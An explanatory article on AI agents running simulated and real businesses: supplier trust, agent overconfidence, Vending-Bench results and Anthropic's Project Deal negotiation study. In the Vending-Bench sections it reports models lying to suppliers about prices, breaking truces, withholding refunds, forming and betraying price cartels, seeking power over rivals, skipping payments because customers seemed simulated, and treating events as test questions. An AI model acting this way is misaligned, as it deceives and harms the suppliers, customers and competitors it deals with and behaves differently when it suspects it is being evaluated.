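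An agent that trusts every supplier can earn less than one that tests them first. Suppose an agent can buy $300 of drinks and resell them for $500, and 80% of suppliers are honest while the rest keep the money. Placing the full order immediately earns an average of 0.8 × 200 − 0.2 × 300 = $100. The agent could instead place a test order a tenth of the size, and order the full amount only if the test order arrives. If dishonest suppliers keep the money from the test order too, this plan earns an average of 0.8 × (20 + 200) − 0.2 × 30 = $170. However, the test doesn't catch a supplier that delivers the small order and then keeps the money from the large one. An agent that only places test orders limits its loss to $30 per order, but earns only $20 on each one that arrives.

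Buying agents can also do badly when nobody lies to them. In 2025, Microsoft researchers built Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market in which some agents buy for customers and others sell for businesses. Buying agents tended to take the first proposal they received, so a business could gain more from responding quickly than from making a better offer. These agents may have judged the first proposal correctly, but they were wrong to act as if no better one would arrive. The researchers also tried to manipulate the buyers, and some models were much easier to mislead than others.

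### Confidence in their own plans

Claudius was optimistic about its own work as well as about other people when it estimated delivery times. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, a February 2026 study, measured agents' optimism about their own work by asking how likely they were to succeed at a task. Some agents predicted a 77% success rate but succeeded 22% of the time.

An error of that size can reverse a business decision. Suppose a plan earns $40 if it works and loses $60 if it fails. At a 77% chance of success, it earns $17 on average, and at 22% it loses $38. An agent that believed its own 77% estimate would go ahead, and might do the same with the next plan. It could learn from its results, but the lessons agents write after a single failure sometimes reflect bad luck.

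The estimates came closest to actual success rates when the researchers asked agents to look for bugs in the work. An agent that only asks itself whether a plan will succeed can answer without considering any specific way it might fail. Looking for bugs makes it search for specific failures, much as Anthropic's procedure made Claudius look up a delivery time before promising one. But an agent can't find a problem it doesn't recognise as one, as Seymour Cash's approvals show.

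In December 2026 Andon Labs published *Make Me a Million-Bench*, a test in which AI agents come up with their own business ideas and use real money to try to sell to real customers. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that three leading models started five businesses each, with $1,000 per business, and that all 15 lost money. One business, which offered same-day funeral programmes, was down $503 after two sales. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89. It made no sales and spent only $65 per business on advertising.

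A new business often spends money before it earns any, and 77 hours is very little time to earn it back. Over such a short period, rank depends mostly on how little an agent spends, and one that never opened a business would have ranked above all three. The ranking is therefore weak evidence that the other models were overconfident.

### Does distrust bring dishonesty?

Several models from 2026 earned much more in Vending-Bench 2 than their predecessors, and some of them deceived their suppliers. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives examples. In one, Claude Opus 5.5 was paying a supplier $1.35 per soda and asked for $1.00, but the supplier refused. The model then told a competing supplier that it was already paying $1.00, and the competitor matched the false price. In this case, the simulated supplier trusted an unsupported claim from the agent.

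Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text available to the model when it wrote the statement, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made up the number on purpose.

Other models mistreated customers and rivals, mostly in Vending-Bench Arena, where several agents run machines at the same location. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 broke 11 truces with rivals, compared with two for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Over six runs, Claude Opus 5 refunded customers $8.54, while GPT-5.6 Sol refunded $655 and still won. GPT-5.6 Sol's refunds averaged about $109 per run, which is small compared with yearly balances of several thousand dollars.

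Reece (2026), quoting TechCrunch, describes how GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals to charge at least $2.15 for drinks that cost them $1.50 each. As soon as they agreed, it lowered its own price to $2.14, undercutting competitors who had counted on it to keep the deal.

Two versions of Claude Opus seem to show a trade-off between decency and caution. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) reports that Opus 4.7 lied and sought power over competitors. Andon Labs found neither behavior in Opus 4.8, which still fixed prices, but less often. However, Opus 4.8 sent roughly thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers, including more than $9,000 for a "membership" in one run, and earned much less.

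However, Opus 4.8 also had problems unrelated to trust. It left its machine mostly empty and rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times per run. It did much better when Andon Labs set it to reason less. Andon Labs suspects that long reasoning filled the model's working memory, so the program had to condense its history more often and the model forgot more. Some of its bad purchases may therefore have been failures of memory. Its better conduct may not have come from kindness, since it seemed worried about being punished when it turned down an unethical action.

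The supposed trade-off mostly disappears when more models are compared. The table shows each model's average balance after a year alone in the simulation, and whether Andon Labs found the model lying to suppliers in any of its tests.

| Model | Final balance | Lied to suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Not found |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Yes |
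| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | Not found |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Yes |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Not found |

The five models that lied averaged about $11,260, and the other three averaged about $10,890. With only eight models, which differ in many other ways, we can't tell from this comparison how much lying affects earnings. The highest earner in the table never lied, according to Andon Labs.

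GPT-5.5 earned less than Opus 4.7 when each ran a machine alone, but Andon Labs reported that it beat Opus 4.7 in the Arena. GPT-5.5 cited real prices to suppliers and refunded every customer with a faulty item, whereas Opus 4.7 invented quotes and refunded nobody. Andon Labs also saw GPT-5.5 take part in price cartels. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that in later games GPT-5.5 never accepted an invitation to collude.

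Those later games also show that misconduct doesn't guarantee profit. Claude Fable 5 was the only one of three models to start price cartels, but it finished behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Early in one run it ruled out price-fixing as unethical and illegal, but it later considered presenting it as "market stabilization".

Too little trust can also cost money. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), reports on Claude Fable 5.2, which had apparently read the paper about the benchmark. The model treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a set-up and customers' complaints as test questions. It was partly right, since the simulation does contain cheats. But it placed only small orders, so it never got wholesale prices, and it bargained weakly and paid 40% more for the same goods. It came 12th with $9,628, while Google's Gemini 4 Carbon made $16,484. Andon Labs said that fear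 of risk was only part of the reason for the model's result.

An agent can become less trusting of other people's claims without becoming less honest in its own. It can ask for an order specification before paying, or for evidence of a vote, without harming an honest supplier or colleague. Inventing a competitor's quote, however, doesn't protect it from being cheated. Training may still link distrust and dishonesty, because a developer who rewards only profit may reward both checking and lying. Vending-Bench 2 creates the same pressure with its instruction that only the model's balance counts.

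It is uncertain how far these findings apply to real shops, because models often recognise that they are in a simulation. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were simulated. Even the best models have also missed most of the available profit. Epoch AI, a research group, cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could earn roughly $63,000 a year, about four times what GPT-6 Astra made.

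### Losses that nobody notices

A shop's owner can see the balance fall, but someone who sends an agent to bargain for them sees only the final deal. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested whether people can tell when a better agent would have got them more.

In December 2025, Claude briefly interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to sell and buy, and each received a $100 budget. Their agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on Slack, with no human involvement until trading ended. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Only one of the four markets was real. Its agents were all Opus, and they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

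The weaker agent, Haiku, cost the people it represented money. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Each difference was about a fifth of the median price of $12. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. The averages may overstate the gap somewhat, because agents chose their own deals and Opus may have found better opportunities.

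Participants rated the fairness of each deal from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning fair to both sides. Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, and they ranked the results without knowing which model had produced them. Seventeen preferred the Opus results and 11 preferred the Haiku results. If the model made no difference to their preferences, a split at least that uneven would occur about a third of the time.

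With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a modest preference for Opus. The participants were also volunteers trading with colleagues, and they may have cared little about a couple of dollars. But they could compare the results of all four markets, which a real customer could not. A company would have learned very little from these satisfaction ratings about whether its agent bargained well.

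Some participants told their agents to negotiate hard or start with very low offers, but this did not help either. These agents did not pay significantly less when buying. They sold items for about $6 more each, but almost all of that increase came from the higher asking prices their owners had set.
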